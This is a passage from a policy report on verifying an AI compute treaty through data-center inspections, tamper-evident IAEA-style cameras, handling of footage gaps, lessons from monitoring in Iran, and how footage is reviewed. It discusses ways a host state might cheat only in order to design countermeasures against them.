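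Inspectors again have to worry about fakes when a host scraps hardware. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so a host could gain by shredding replicas and keeping the originals. Before the shredder ran, inspectors would need to open the trays, identify as many accelerators as they could and send a few for laboratory examination. Shredding inside the building is much safer than sending whole trays to a recycler, because only fragments have to leave.

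Accelerators could also leave the building hidden in ordinary waste. Data centers throw out a lot of cardboard, foam and old cable, and no one expects a waste container to have a serial number. A simple remedy would be to crush all waste in a compactor, in view of a camera, before it goes out. This would probably ruin any hidden accelerator, and the host would lose little by agreeing to it.

Spare trays should stay in a sealed storeroom inside the monitored area and leave it only with a work order for a particular rack. Since they are already boxed, they would otherwise be the easiest trays on the site to steal. Some operators may prefer to keep spares at a regional depot that serves several data centers, in which case the parties would have to declare the depot and watch its exits too.

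### Hardware coming in

The monitors at Votkinsk and Magna focused on what left the plants. At a data center, arrivals matter too. A host that wants to swap a real tray for a dummy may have to bring the dummy in. It might also bring in undeclared accelerators and run them inside the declared building, where they would be hard to notice from outside. Adding one secret rack to 1,400 would raise the site's power use by less than a tenth of a percent.

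Inspectors could use much the same procedure in reverse for hardware arriving at the dock. The host would declare each delivery, and inspectors would check the seals, read the identifiers, compare the list with the manufacturer's shipping records, and test a sample before installation. This comparison depends on control of the supply chain, which Scher and Thiergart consider necessary for tracking chips by inspection. If smugglers can buy accelerators that appear in no manufacturer's records, inspectors will not be able to tell from the records that any are missing.

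Watching both directions also gives inspectors a running total:

trays now on site = trays at the last count + arrivals − departures

If the last count was 25,200 trays and the dock records show 300 arrivals and 252 departures, the site should have 25,248. A count of 25,247 means a tray left by another route or somebody made a mistake. The total would not change if the host swapped a real tray for a dummy, so inspectors also have to compare identifiers.

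Some dummy trays are made inside the building. If a technician removes the two circuit boards from a genuine tray at the repair bench and puts the empty tray back in its rack, the arrival records will still be accurate, and the boards will be the only things to catch at the exit.

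## Tamper-evident cameras and gaps in the footage

A camera in a data hall has to work for months in a building that the host controls. Afterwards, inspectors need to know whether its pictures are genuine and whether any are missing. The best-documented camera built for this purpose is the IAEA's Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), which took more than five years to develop (Hadfi, 2014, *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*). The IAEA planned to start installing it in 2012 and had almost finished replacing its older cameras by mid-2025. An AI inspectorate short of time would do better to adapt this design than to start its own.

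### Inside the camera

Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes a camera with a 5-megapixel sensor that takes up to one picture a second. The camera saves each picture on an internal memory card, and a recorder in a separate cabinet copies the pictures to a second card and then to a pair of identical drives. The camera and the recorder have their own backup batteries, and the camera regularly sends messages about whether it is working.

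Five megapixels is a little low for a data hall. A five-megapixel picture is about 2,600 pixels wide, so it would cover six or seven racks instead of ten at the level of detail calculated for the aisle cameras.

The camera signs every picture before it leaves the housing. It computes a digest, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. It then signs the digest with its own secret key, as an accelerator does in attestation, except that the inspectorate, rather than the manufacturer, issues the certificate. Finally, it encrypts the picture so that only someone with the right key can view it.

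A host that copies a camera's secret key can forge its signatures. The IAEA Bulletin describes a protected core that holds the keys, the critical electronics and the optical sensor. The sensor has to be inside the core because the host could otherwise unplug it and feed old footage into the signing electronics. If somebody breaks into the housing, the camera destroys its keys. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* explains how one of the agency's electronic seals does this. A foil of fine wires lines the inside of the case to detect drilling, and an emergency battery that lasts about ten years keeps enough power in reserve to erase the keys.

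| Part | Interference | What inspectors can tell afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and tamper sensors | Somebody opens the camera | The keys are gone, and the camera has a record of the event |
| Signature | Somebody edits or replaces a picture | The signature does not match |
| Running number on each picture | Somebody deletes a picture | A number is missing |
| Encryption | Somebody copies the pictures | Nothing, but the copies are unreadable |
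| Internal memory card | Somebody destroys the recorder | The camera still has its pictures |
| Backup batteries | Somebody cuts the power | The pictures continue until the batteries run out |
| Status messages | Somebody disables the whole camera | The messages stop, which helps date the interference |

These parts make secret tampering visible as a gap in the footage, but none of them shows who interfered or what they did while the camera was off. Inspectors then have to deal with the gap.

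The security methods also become outdated. The 2012 design signs pictures with an algorithm called DSA, which the US standards agency stopped approving for new signatures in 2023. A camera that will stay on a ceiling for ten years needs a secure way to change algorithms.

### A genuine picture of a false scene

A valid signature shows which camera took a picture and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real. If the host holds a printed photograph of the racks in front of the lens, the camera will sign a picture of the print.

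Someone could deceive a camera by holding a printed image of the scene in front of its lens. The IAEA calls this "in-front-of-lens tampering", and in 2011 it was developing a laser range finder for its older cameras to counter the problem. The range finder would measure a much shorter distance to a print held a few centimeters from the lens than to a rack across the aisle.

Covering the lens with a printed photo of the scene is easier when the camera takes pictures infrequently. If it takes one picture a minute, a technician who knows the timing has almost 60 seconds to clip the print in place. Random timing would make this risky, and a second camera with the first in view would probably record the technician. The inspectorate could also install a small lamp in the camera's view that changes color unpredictably. A print could not reproduce the changes, though a screen showing doctored live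 video might.

These measures do not help if someone stages the room itself. The replica servers in the Super Micro case would have looked just as convincing in footage from a secure camera as in footage from an ordinary one.

### The host's cameras or the inspectorate's

A host has good reasons to prefer its own security cameras. They are already installed, and the host controls who sees the footage, which may show customers' equipment or the layout of a secret project. The host may also suspect that a foreign camera is a spying device. In 2021 Iranian officials suggested that saboteurs had used IAEA cameras to help attack a workshop. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, dismissed the idea and showed reporters one of the cameras.

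The inspectorate objects that the host could edit its own footage, change the clock or switch the system off. Adding protection to ordinary cameras is also difficult. By 2011 the IAEA had repeatedly looked for commercial systems and found none that was immediately suitable, and even the closest would have needed expensive changes. The agency therefore relies on a legal right to bring its own equipment, which *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) lists among the provisions of its verification agreement for European plants.

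Cankaya would not fully trust either side's cameras, because he or she treats any chip that the relying party did not make domestically as untrustworthy, even after an inspection. For network taps, Cankaya's solution is to give the host a copy of everything that leaves the device. A similar rule could work for cameras. They would send all their data through one cable whose traffic the host can record, and the host would hold a key to view the images. The inspectorate could also bring more cameras than it needs and let the host choose a few at random to take apart.

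The NGSS already supports much of this. Hadfi reports that the IAEA has joint-use procedures that let several inspectorates and states share the data securely and review it independently. National authorities sometimes supply the cameras for joint use, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

If the host refuses to let pictures leave the building, the parties could adapt another of Cankaya's ideas, proposed for records of what the chips compute. The host would keep the pictures and send the inspectorate only a cryptographic digest of each one as the camera takes it. Inspectors could later ask to see a random selection on site, and any edited picture would fail to match its digest. The host could still refuse to show the pictures, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a gap in the footage.

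On balance, the inspectorate should own the cameras its conclusions depend on and share the pictures with the host. The host's security cameras would still be useful as a second record, especially if the host sends the inspectorate digests of that footage every day.

### How often cameras fail

Published failure rates for safeguards cameras are scarce and hard to compare. In 1986 the IAEA's film cameras had a reliability of 95.7 percent, including human mistakes, according to *Transition to CCTV surveillance for safeguards*. The agency now reports better than 99.9 percent, but this figure combines surveillance systems, radiation instruments, other unattended monitors and electronic seals. The IAEA bases it on the number of failures divided by the number of times it used a system. The figure doesn't account for how long each failure lasts, so it can't be used to conclude that the average camera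 is off for only nine hours a year.

Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, report a more useful figure for the digital cameras that preceded the NGSS, which had one failure in 170 unit-months of field tests, or about one per camera every 14 years. At that rate, a site with 280 cameras, enough to cover the front and back of 1,400 racks, would have about 20 failures a year. But one failure is very little data, so the true rate could plausibly have been as high as one per camera every 30 months.

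The cameras did worse in service than in the tests. Soon after the IAEA approved them in 1998, some began to show the wrong dates and lose their settings. The designer blamed a timing circuit and released a fix in December 1999, but upgraded cameras failed in the same way the following spring. In August 2000 a German laboratory reproduced the fault by bombarding a camera with neutrons. The IAEA had not mentioned radiation in its specifications, and it had installed some cameras where neutron levels were high. Finding and correcting the problem cost the US support program more than $500,000, not including independent tests.

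Data centers have hot air, constant vibration, electrical noise and coolant that can leak, so an inspectorate should run its cameras in a working AI hall for several months before relying on them. Wrong dates on the footage would be particularly damaging, because inspectors might be unable to say when a gap began.

Overlapping views help if the cameras fail independently. Suppose each camera is off 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Two independent cameras watching the same rack would both be off for about 53 minutes a year. But if they share a recorder that is off 0.1 percent of the time, the rack will go unwatched for at least 8.7 hours a year. The second camera needs its own power supply and recorder.

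A seal is often a better backup than a second camera. An electronic seal on a rack door keeps its own record, so if the camera fails and the seal shows that the door stayed shut, inspectors may not have to recount that rack.

By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed laser curtains at five facilities to detect anything entering a storage area. A curtain could protect a row of idle racks, but technicians would constantly set it off in a busy aisle. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists non-optical surveillance as an example of the new camera capabilities the agency wants outside support for.

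### Iran from 2021 to 2026

The longest gaps in IAEA monitoring of Iran had political rather than technical causes. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA used cameras to monitor some places that ordinary safeguards don't cover, including workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuges resemble AI accelerators more than uranium does because they are manufactured items that inspectors can count and a state could run in a hidden building.

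In February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures. It agreed to let the cameras keep recording for three months, but it would keep the recordings in Iran and give them to the IAEA only if the United States lifted its sanctions. Iran extended this arrangement by a month and then let it lapse, although the cameras remained. In September it agreed to let inspectors service the cameras and replace their memory cards. The used cards stayed in Iran under IAEA and Iranian seals.

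The agreement did not solve the problem at Karaj, a centrifuge workshop damaged by an attack in June 2021. Iran had taken down the four IAEA cameras there. Inspectors examined them that September and found one badly damaged and another destroyed, with its memory missing. Iran agreed to replacements only in December. The IAEA told its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee it, that the lack of cameras at Karaj had seriously affected its ability to restore continuity of knowledge.

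In June 2022 the Board criticized Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras that it had accepted under the 2015 deal. About 40 others, which its ordinary safeguards agreement required, kept working.

Over the following year, the IAEA told its Board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows (two key parts), heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It said it could not restore this knowledge even if Iran returned to the deal. It could only set a new baseline, which would require the stored recordings, Iran's own records and additional verification. The agency warned that this would take considerable time and that the result would be less certain the longer the gap lasted. The IAEA reinstalled some cameras in centrifuge workshops in 2023, but Iran kept those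 recordings too.

Ordinary inspections continued until Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or around ten significant quantities. The agency later told its Board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the declared material at the bombed sites. To rebuild a baseline, it wanted Iran to report on those sites and their material, and inspectors would then check the report.

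Iran and the IAEA reached an understanding in Cairo later that year on how to restore inspections. In October 2025 Grossi said that inspections were proceeding but that there was "still some way to go", according to Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests*. Iran declared the understanding void in November, after the Board passed another resolution critical of Iran.

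A new war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again. In a report on November 13, the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" toward letting inspectors back in (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The agency also said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has not let it inspect (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

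Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At an IAEA Board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's envoy replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). By then the IAEA had gone 17 months without access to the sites bombed in June 2025.

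The IAEA's cameras in Iran ran for more than a year, but inspectors learned nothing from them because Iran had the memory cards. The IAEA says that in Ukraine, remote data collection and other monitoring equipment helped it maintain continuity of knowledge at sites where the war limited inspectors' access. An AI agreement should therefore require data center cameras to transmit images as they record them. If a host cut the connection, the inspectorate would still have the images it had already received.

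An AI inspectorate might also find it easier to rebuild a baseline than the IAEA did in Iran. Iran made its own centrifuges, so the IAEA had no outside figure to compare with Iran's records. Most countries buy their accelerators from abroad, and the manufacturer's sales records would provide such a figure. Those records would be much less help in a country that makes its own chips.

### After a gap in a data center

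Suppose a camera watching ten racks fails on a Saturday night and comes back on Sunday. Inspectors should first work out how long the racks went unwatched. They can be sure only of the last correctly signed picture before the gap and the first one after it. Since a faulty camera may also have a faulty clock, they should compare its timestamps with when its pictures and status messages reached the inspectorate.

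The length of the gap limits how many trays the host could have replaced. At four minutes a tray, one crew could replace 15 trays an hour, and all 180 trays in the ten racks in 12 hours. The last column shows how long the missing accelerators, once transported and installed, would need to perform 10²³ operations, the draft treaty's lower training limit.

| Length of gap | Trays one crew could swap | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²³ operations |
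|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 32 | 37 days |
| 1 hour | 15 | 240 | 5 days |
| 12 hours | 180 | 2,880 | 10 hours |

A second crew would double the first two figures for trays. The host would also need a replica ready for every tray it took, because the camera would show any empty slots when it resumed recording. Very short gaps matter less. If a camera that takes a picture every minute loses one, the racks go unwatched for two minutes, which is too short for a four-minute swap. Inspectors could ignore such losses if tests confirmed that no crew could swap a tray in two minutes.

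While a team travels to the site, reviewers should look for other records of the same hours. Another camera may have had a partial view. Seals may show that the rack doors stayed shut, and the inspectorate's power meters may show that the trays kept running. If the exit cameras worked throughout and recorded nothing large enough to hold an accelerator leaving, any missing hardware is probably still in the building. The host's security footage and door logs come last, because the host could have changed them. They are more convincing if the inspectorate had their digests before the gap.

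Unless independent records cover the whole gap, inspectors should recount the hardware. If the gap affects ten racks, they should check all 180 trays. One team could read the trays' electronic identifiers in six hours, and ten teams could open every tray in nine hours. Sampling makes more sense after a larger failure. If a recorder serving eight cameras broke down, 80 racks with 1,440 trays would be in doubt. Ten teams could still read every identifier in about five hours, but opening every tray would take them nine working days. Opening a random 30 percent, as in the first count, would take just under three days.

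Inspectors could recount two or more data centers at the same time or within a short period, as the IAEA sometimes does when inspecting facilities, to stop the host from borrowing trays from one data center for the recount at another. The inspectorate should also have an automatic right to the recount. The IAEA can request a special inspection when it finds a state's explanations inadequate, but it has to consult the state first, and even a few days of talks could give a data center's host time to bring the hardware back.

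The recount becomes the new baseline for those racks, but it can't show where the trays were during the gap. The host could have used them somewhere else and returned them. A weekend would leave little time for computing once the trays had been moved and reinstalled, but if the gap lasted several months, the host could complete a forbidden training run and still pass the recount.

### Why innocent gaps help a cheater

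A host can disable a camera with less risk of detection if cameras often fail by themselves. Suppose a site averages 20 innocent failures a year and the host causes two more. Inspectors would see 22 failures, and at least that many would occur by chance in about one year out of three. If the site averaged only one innocent failure a year, two acts of sabotage would raise the total to three, and at least that many would occur by chance in about one year out of twelve.

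The host can prepare replicas, wait for a camera to fail on its own and then swap the trays. Cameras should therefore give no outward sign, such as a status light, that they have stopped working, and the inspectorate should avoid announcing a fault before someone is ready to respond. These measures would not hide a power cut that affects a whole hall.

Frequent gaps also wear down the inspectors. If each of 20 failures a year requires a recount of 180 trays, inspectors must check 3,600 trays a year, and the host will complain about the interruptions. Both sides will be tempted to skip the recount when a failure looks accidental, so a host could cheat by staging a failure that looks like an accident.

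The best defense is to make the recount automatic after any gap, whatever the cause. Inspectors could then open a rack without first proving sabotage, and an honest host would have a reason to protect the cameras' power and cables. Quick repairs would leave fewer trays in doubt. The NGSS allows third parties to replace some parts without access to its protected core, so the host's technicians could do simple repairs. The inspectorate should send every failed camera to a laboratory and check whether failures cluster around particular racks, shifts or technicians.

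## How inspectors review footage, and what it costs

An inspectorate learns that a tray is missing only when someone reviews the footage of its removal. The IAEA has reviewed surveillance pictures since cameras used film, so its practice is the best guide to footage review, although it publishes little about how long the work takes.

### From the camera to a conclusion

Suppose the operator of a nuclear reactor declares that it moved one cask (a heavy container) of used fuel out of the cooling pool in May. To check this, the IAEA first needs the pictures. Some cameras send them to the agency over a secure link, which saves trips and gives early warning of failing equipment. The agency monitored 165 facilities remotely in 2023, according to an IAEA fact sheet. At other sites, inspectors have to visit to collect the pictures or review them there, and some operators don't allow images to leave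 the building.

The inspector then checks that the pictures are authentic and complete. Software verifies the digital signatures and looks for missing or black pictures. Any gap triggers the procedures for lost footage.

Next, the software compares each picture with earlier ones and marks the scene changes. The inspector plays the marked events backward and forward and looks at the same minutes from other cameras. *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* (Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of review: a general check of the footage, a search for specific events, and an investigation of something odd that another instrument recorded. An investigation is presumably the quickest, because the inspector already knows which minutes to look at.

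The inspector then compares the events with the operator's declaration. The pictures should show one cask entering the pool, coming out and leaving on the declared date. A second cask, or a declared cask that appears in no picture, would need an explanation. The inspector records either that the footage agrees with the declaration or that the operator needs to explain a discrepancy.

The same procedure would work in a data center, with work orders in place of the operator's declaration. The main difference is that inspectors would have many more comparisons to make. A reactor operator may move a few casks in a month, while technicians at a data center with 25,200 trays would replace 252 a month if 1 percent needed repair each month.

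### Cameras, inspectors and money

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the IAEA's latest figures, which come from a video the agency showed at a symposium in November 2026. Older figures fill some of the gaps.

| Measure | Figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras | nearly 1,400 | 2025 |
| Inspections and other field verifications | nearly 3,000 | 2025 |
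| Facilities monitored remotely | 165 | 2023 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 | 2023 |
| Safeguards staff | 848 | 2023 |
| Regular safeguards budget | €162 million | 2023 |
| Pictures taken | no published total | – |
| Hours spent on review | no published total | – |

The IAEA has a core group of over 275 inspectors, according to an undated agency brochure. If they did all the fieldwork, each would spend about 52 days a year at nuclear sites. Inspectors review footage both at the sites and in the office, but the agency does not separate the time this takes from time spent on other work.

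The number of pictures is also unclear. The IAEA Bulletin mentions "over a million pieces" of data from cameras and other sensors without giving a period. That can hardly be a year's total. If all 1,400 cameras took one picture every ten minutes, they would pass a million in five days and reach about 74 million in a year. At one picture a minute, the yearly total would be about 740 million. The real figure depends on how often each camera takes a picture, which the IAEA does not publish.

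Dividing the 2023 budget by the number of staff gives roughly €191,000 per person, or €120 for each of 1,600 working hours a year. This is more than a reviewer earns, since the budget also pays for laboratories, travel and equipment, but an inspectorate would have to pay for most of those too. At that rate, an extra hour of review every working day would cost about €30,000 a year.

Equipment costs less than staff. According to the IAEA, its safeguards department had about 55,600 registered items by June 2025, from cameras to computers, which had cost over €259 million. That is about one and a half times the department's annual budget, but the equipment often lasts many years.

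Training inspectors also takes longer than getting cameras. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course, and only 11 completed it in the year to June 2025. An AI inspectorate could train people much faster if they only reviewed footage, but they would still have to learn what a legitimate repair looks like on each generation of hardware.

### Three generations of review tools

When the IAEA used Super-8 film, reviewers had to look through the developed frames. Early image-processing aids reduced this work by comparing successive pictures and marking those that differed. This let reviewers skip nights when nothing changed in a storage hall, but the aids did not distinguish a fuel cask from a cleaner's cart.

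Inspectorates have used the General Advanced Review Software (GARS) for more than two decades. The software, designed for the digital cameras that came before the NGSS, can detect scene changes, black images and missing scenes. Cui and colleagues found these functions too limited to filter out irrelevant footage, so inspectors do most of the review by eye.

The GARS review software also fell behind the cameras. In late 2017 the IAEA was replacing its old cameras worldwide but had no replacement for GARS under way, according to Cui (2019), in *Safeguards Technology Development Program Annual Report of FY 2018*. GARS could make only limited use of the new cameras' features and of data from other types of sensor, so the agency had paid for better cameras years before its inspectors could use them fully. An AI inspectorate should order the review software along with the cameras and test the two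 together.

*Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes the replacement, software of the same name that plays synchronized pictures from several cameras, old and new. Reviewers can arrange the views to follow an object from one area to the next, examine the data that a camera records about itself, save a half-finished review and produce a more informative report. NGSR also detects motion better than GARS does.

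IAEA inspectors who tried NGSR expected it to cut review time significantly. Thomas and colleagues, who helped build it, don't say by how much, and the inspectors' expectation is weaker evidence than a timed comparison would be. The IAEA has since added machine-learning tools to NGSR and authorized their use at seven facilities in Canada.

A separate program, the Integrated Review and Analysis Package, handles data from different kinds of instruments. The IAEA authorized it for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025, and is developing an extension that would process data in near real time for a used-fuel repository in Finland and two facilities in Japan. Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira note in *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* (2022) that a growing number of nuclear facilities need such fast analysis, and that existing ways of working make it difficult.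 Fast analysis matters more for accelerators than for most nuclear material, because a host that stole four racks could finish a forbidden training run in ten days.

### Why scene-change detection marks so much

The simplest scene-change detector compares the brightness of each pixel in two successive pictures. It counts the pixels that changed by more than some amount *a*, and marks an event if the count exceeds a threshold *b*. The calculation doesn't depend on what the pixels show. A person walking past, a crane moving overhead or a lamp switching on can change far more pixels than the object inspectors care about.

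In a data hall, any threshold low enough to catch a moving tray would also mark nearly everyone who walks down the aisle. In the view that covers ten racks, the front of a tray takes up about 310 by 28 pixels, or 8,700 pixels. A technician 1.7 meters tall and half a meter wide covers about 350,000 pixels, 40 times as many, and more when standing close to the camera.

Reviewers can limit the comparison to the fronts of the racks. This excludes the blinking lights on the ceiling but not the people, who pass between the camera and the racks. Reviewers can also compare the last picture before a technician arrives with the first one after the technician leaves. This would reveal an empty slot, but not a replica put in place of an accelerator.

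If technicians visit an aisle 40 times a day and replace a tray once, 39 of the 40 marked events are irrelevant. At 30 seconds per event, the reviewer spends 20 minutes finding one replacement, which will almost always be an honest repair.

Most nuclear footage is irrelevant because it shows the daily operation of the plant, in which no cask or fuel moves. Cui and colleagues name this as a main reason reviews take so long.

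### Used fuel on its way to dry storage

IAEA inspectors told Cui and colleagues that some of their most time-consuming reviews are of footage of used fuel being moved from a cooling pool to dry storage. The operator loads the fuel into a cask under water, dries the cask and takes it to another building or site. Inspectors can't easily verify the fuel again after the cask is closed, so they need a good record of the move.

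Moving one cask can take one to two weeks. At one picture a minute, four cameras would take about 81,000 pictures in two weeks. People, cranes, casks and fuel assemblies move through the picture during that time, and the scene-change detector marks them all. Inspectors have to follow one cask through several camera views. Cui and colleagues call this difficult even when the cask is standing still. Inspectors are also under heavy pressure to finish quickly.

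Canada has a lot of this review work because its CANDU reactors refuel while running and steadily produce used fuel. For this type of reactor, Cui lists separate review tasks for the cask in the reactor hall, the cask under water, the underwater fueling machine, and the trip through the loading bay and by truck to dry storage. The IAEA and Canada are introducing a system that relies on equipment to monitor fuel loading and transfers at 19 CANDU reactors (Kanasewich, *Canada’s Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*). Using more equipment reduces the days inspectors spend on site but gives them more data to review.

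The closest equivalent in a data center is upgrading a whole hall. For weeks, crews would move racks past several cameras, and almost every picture would contain a scene change. An inspectorate should plan for extra reviewers during upgrades, or keep people on site and rely less on the footage.

### How people miss rare events

Even careful reviewers miss things, and the best evidence on how many comes from psychology experiments. In 1948 Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist studying wartime radar operators, published *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, for two hours, and had to respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

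Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who could not stop the clock, a footage reviewer can pause and go back. But people miss rare things even when they set their own pace, and they give up the search sooner when they rarely find anything. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

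Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people pressed the "no" key by mistake, out of habit. When they let participants correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Two years later Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe repeated the test with harder pictures resembling luggage X-rays, and people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct their answers. Footage of a partly hidden tray in a busy aisle seems closer to the harder pictures.

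None of these experiments used safeguards footage, and violations would be far rarer than 1 percent of events, so a reviewer could work for a whole career without seeing one. A 30 percent miss rate is therefore a reasonable planning assumption, but it is not a measured rate. If reviewers miss 30 percent of violations, the cameras would have to show the removal of a single tray clearly at least 43 percent of the time to give a 30 percent chance of detecting it, since 0.43 × 0.7 is about 0.3.

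Fast playback makes brief events easier to miss. One camera taking a picture every minute produces 10,080 pictures a week. At five pictures a second, a reviewer could watch them all in 34 minutes, but a four-minute tray replacement would be on the screen for less than a second. Marked events help, even though many are false, because the reviewer can slow down for them.

Reviewers who concentrate on one kind of event may also overlook another. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average growth, but 20 of the radiologists did not report it. A reviewer looking for trays sliding out of racks might miss someone carrying a GPU module out of a storeroom.

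A second reviewer would catch some of these misses, but probably not a removal that a technician's back hid from the camera.

Test clips are a better remedy. The inspectorate could film staged tray thefts and mix them into the footage without telling the reviewers, as some airports insert false weapons into X-ray images. Reviewers would then see apparent violations more often. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterward. The inspectorate could also use the clips to measure reviewers' performance. If a reviewer catches all of 30 staged thefts, the inspectorate can be 95 percent confident that the reviewer misses fewer than about one in ten thefts of that kind. The inspectorate would have to keep the clips separate from the signed originals so that nobody could later mistake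 a staged theft for evidence.

### From a suspicious clip to a finding

Suppose a reviewer sees a tray slide out of slot 8 of rack 112 and can't find a work order for it. The inspectorate could handle the clip in the following steps.

| Step | What it settles | Who decides in an international body | Who decides if rival states inspect each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second review | Whether the pictures show an unreported change | The head of the review team | The inspecting state's review team |
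| Question to the host | Whether there is an innocent explanation | The inspectors responsible for that state | Inspectors, then diplomats if the host refuses to answer |
| Check of records | Whether the explanation fits the other evidence | The same inspectors, with technical specialists | Experts from each side, separately or together |
| Recount | Whether hardware is missing or false | The inspectorate, if it has an automatic right | The inspecting state, if it has the same right |
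| Formal finding | Whether the host broke the agreement | A board of member states | Each government for itself |

The second reviewer should see the clip without knowing what the first one thought it showed. Even if the two disagree, the inspectorate should check the rack, because visiting one rack costs little compared with losing a tray. Software can help find the clip, but people should judge what it shows. IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 outside experts, concludes that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

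When the inspectorate has a question about a clip, it would be safer to start by asking the host for all the service records from that aisle for the week. A host who sees the clip first learns what the camera can see and can invent a story to fit. An honest host can provide the records in a few minutes, and the request doesn't reveal which event a dishonest host would need to explain. The inspectorate can show the clip after the host has committed to an account.

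While a team travels to open the rack, reviewers would check that account against repair records and the other evidence they would use after a gap in the footage.

Most cases would probably end at this stage, when inspectors learn that a technician opened the wrong slot or forgot the paperwork. The inspectorate should keep a record of these cases, because ten forgotten work orders on one night shift look more suspicious than ten spread across a year. The IAEA also wants to get better at this, and its 2026 list of priorities for outside support includes the ability to record problems and follow-up work in a way that helps resolve anomalies.

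If the recount finds a false tray, or the host refuses to allow a recount, the inspectors refer the case to others. At the IAEA, a group of specialists for each state evaluates all the information about it, including footage and satellite images. Committees from across the safeguards department review that group's reports, and separate teams check a selection of them each year. The director general then reports serious cases to the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member states vote on whether a state has failed to comply, and the IAEA's statute requires them to report noncompliance to the UN Security Council.

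Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act without proof that material went missing if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that there was no diversion. The IAEA warned Iran about this in a letter on January 29, 2026. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the agency wrote that without reports and access it could not conclude that all declared material had stayed in peaceful use.

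An AI agreement should include a similar rule. A clip of a tray leaving its slot rarely proves where the tray went, and a host could block a case forever if inspectors had to show that somebody used the accelerators for a forbidden training run. But the rule could also put a host in violation because an accident destroyed its records.

The IAEA has been slow to take formal steps. In its quickest well-known case, the agency asked North Korea in February 1993 for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board found it in noncompliance on April 1, about seven weeks after the request. Inspectors found uranium traces in Iran in 2019 and 2020, and the agency was still asking for credible explanations in June 2025, when the Board declared Iran in noncompliance. In September 2026 the agency asked the UN to hold Iran accountable, according to CNN's *Cameras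 disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026).

Eight stolen trays could complete the smaller forbidden training run in nine days, so even seven weeks is too slow. The parties would have to set deadlines in the agreement, such as one day for the second review, one more for the host's answer and three for the recount. If the host refused a recount, the matter could go to the board within a week. The agreement could also require the host to shut down the affected hall until inspectors had opened the rack, which would give the host a strong reason to answer quickly.

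### When the reviewers work for a rival

If the United States and China inspected each other, each government would review footage from the other's data centers and decide whether to accuse it of a violation. Each could probably assign more image analysts than the IAEA has inspectors, and they would look hard for violations. But the host would have reason to suspect that some of the inspecting government's questions were attempts to learn about its data center. The inspecting government might also exaggerate weak evidence if it wanted to leave the agreement, or ignore strong evidence to preserve it.

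The larger difference is that the INF Treaty had no board that could settle a dispute. The two sides took complaints to a joint commission in which neither could outvote the other. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, commission meetings in 2016 and 2017 did not resolve the matter, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Much of the American evidence came from intelligence that the United States was unwilling to reveal in full, so other governments could not easily judge it.

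Signed footage would be easier to use in a dispute, because both sides could hold identical copies and discuss them without exposing a spy. The parties could also name a few technical experts from other countries in advance to watch any disputed clip and attend the recount. Neither government would have to accept the experts' opinion, but it would be harder to dismiss than a rival's accusation.

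## Automated analysis of footage

Software can examine every image from every camera, which would take more people than any inspectorate could afford. Reviewers then mainly watch the footage that the software flags, so they will probably never see a theft it misses. Safeguards researchers have tried four ways of choosing which footage to flag. They ran their experiments in nuclear plants and laboratories, so applying the results to data centers takes some judgment.

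### Pixel changes

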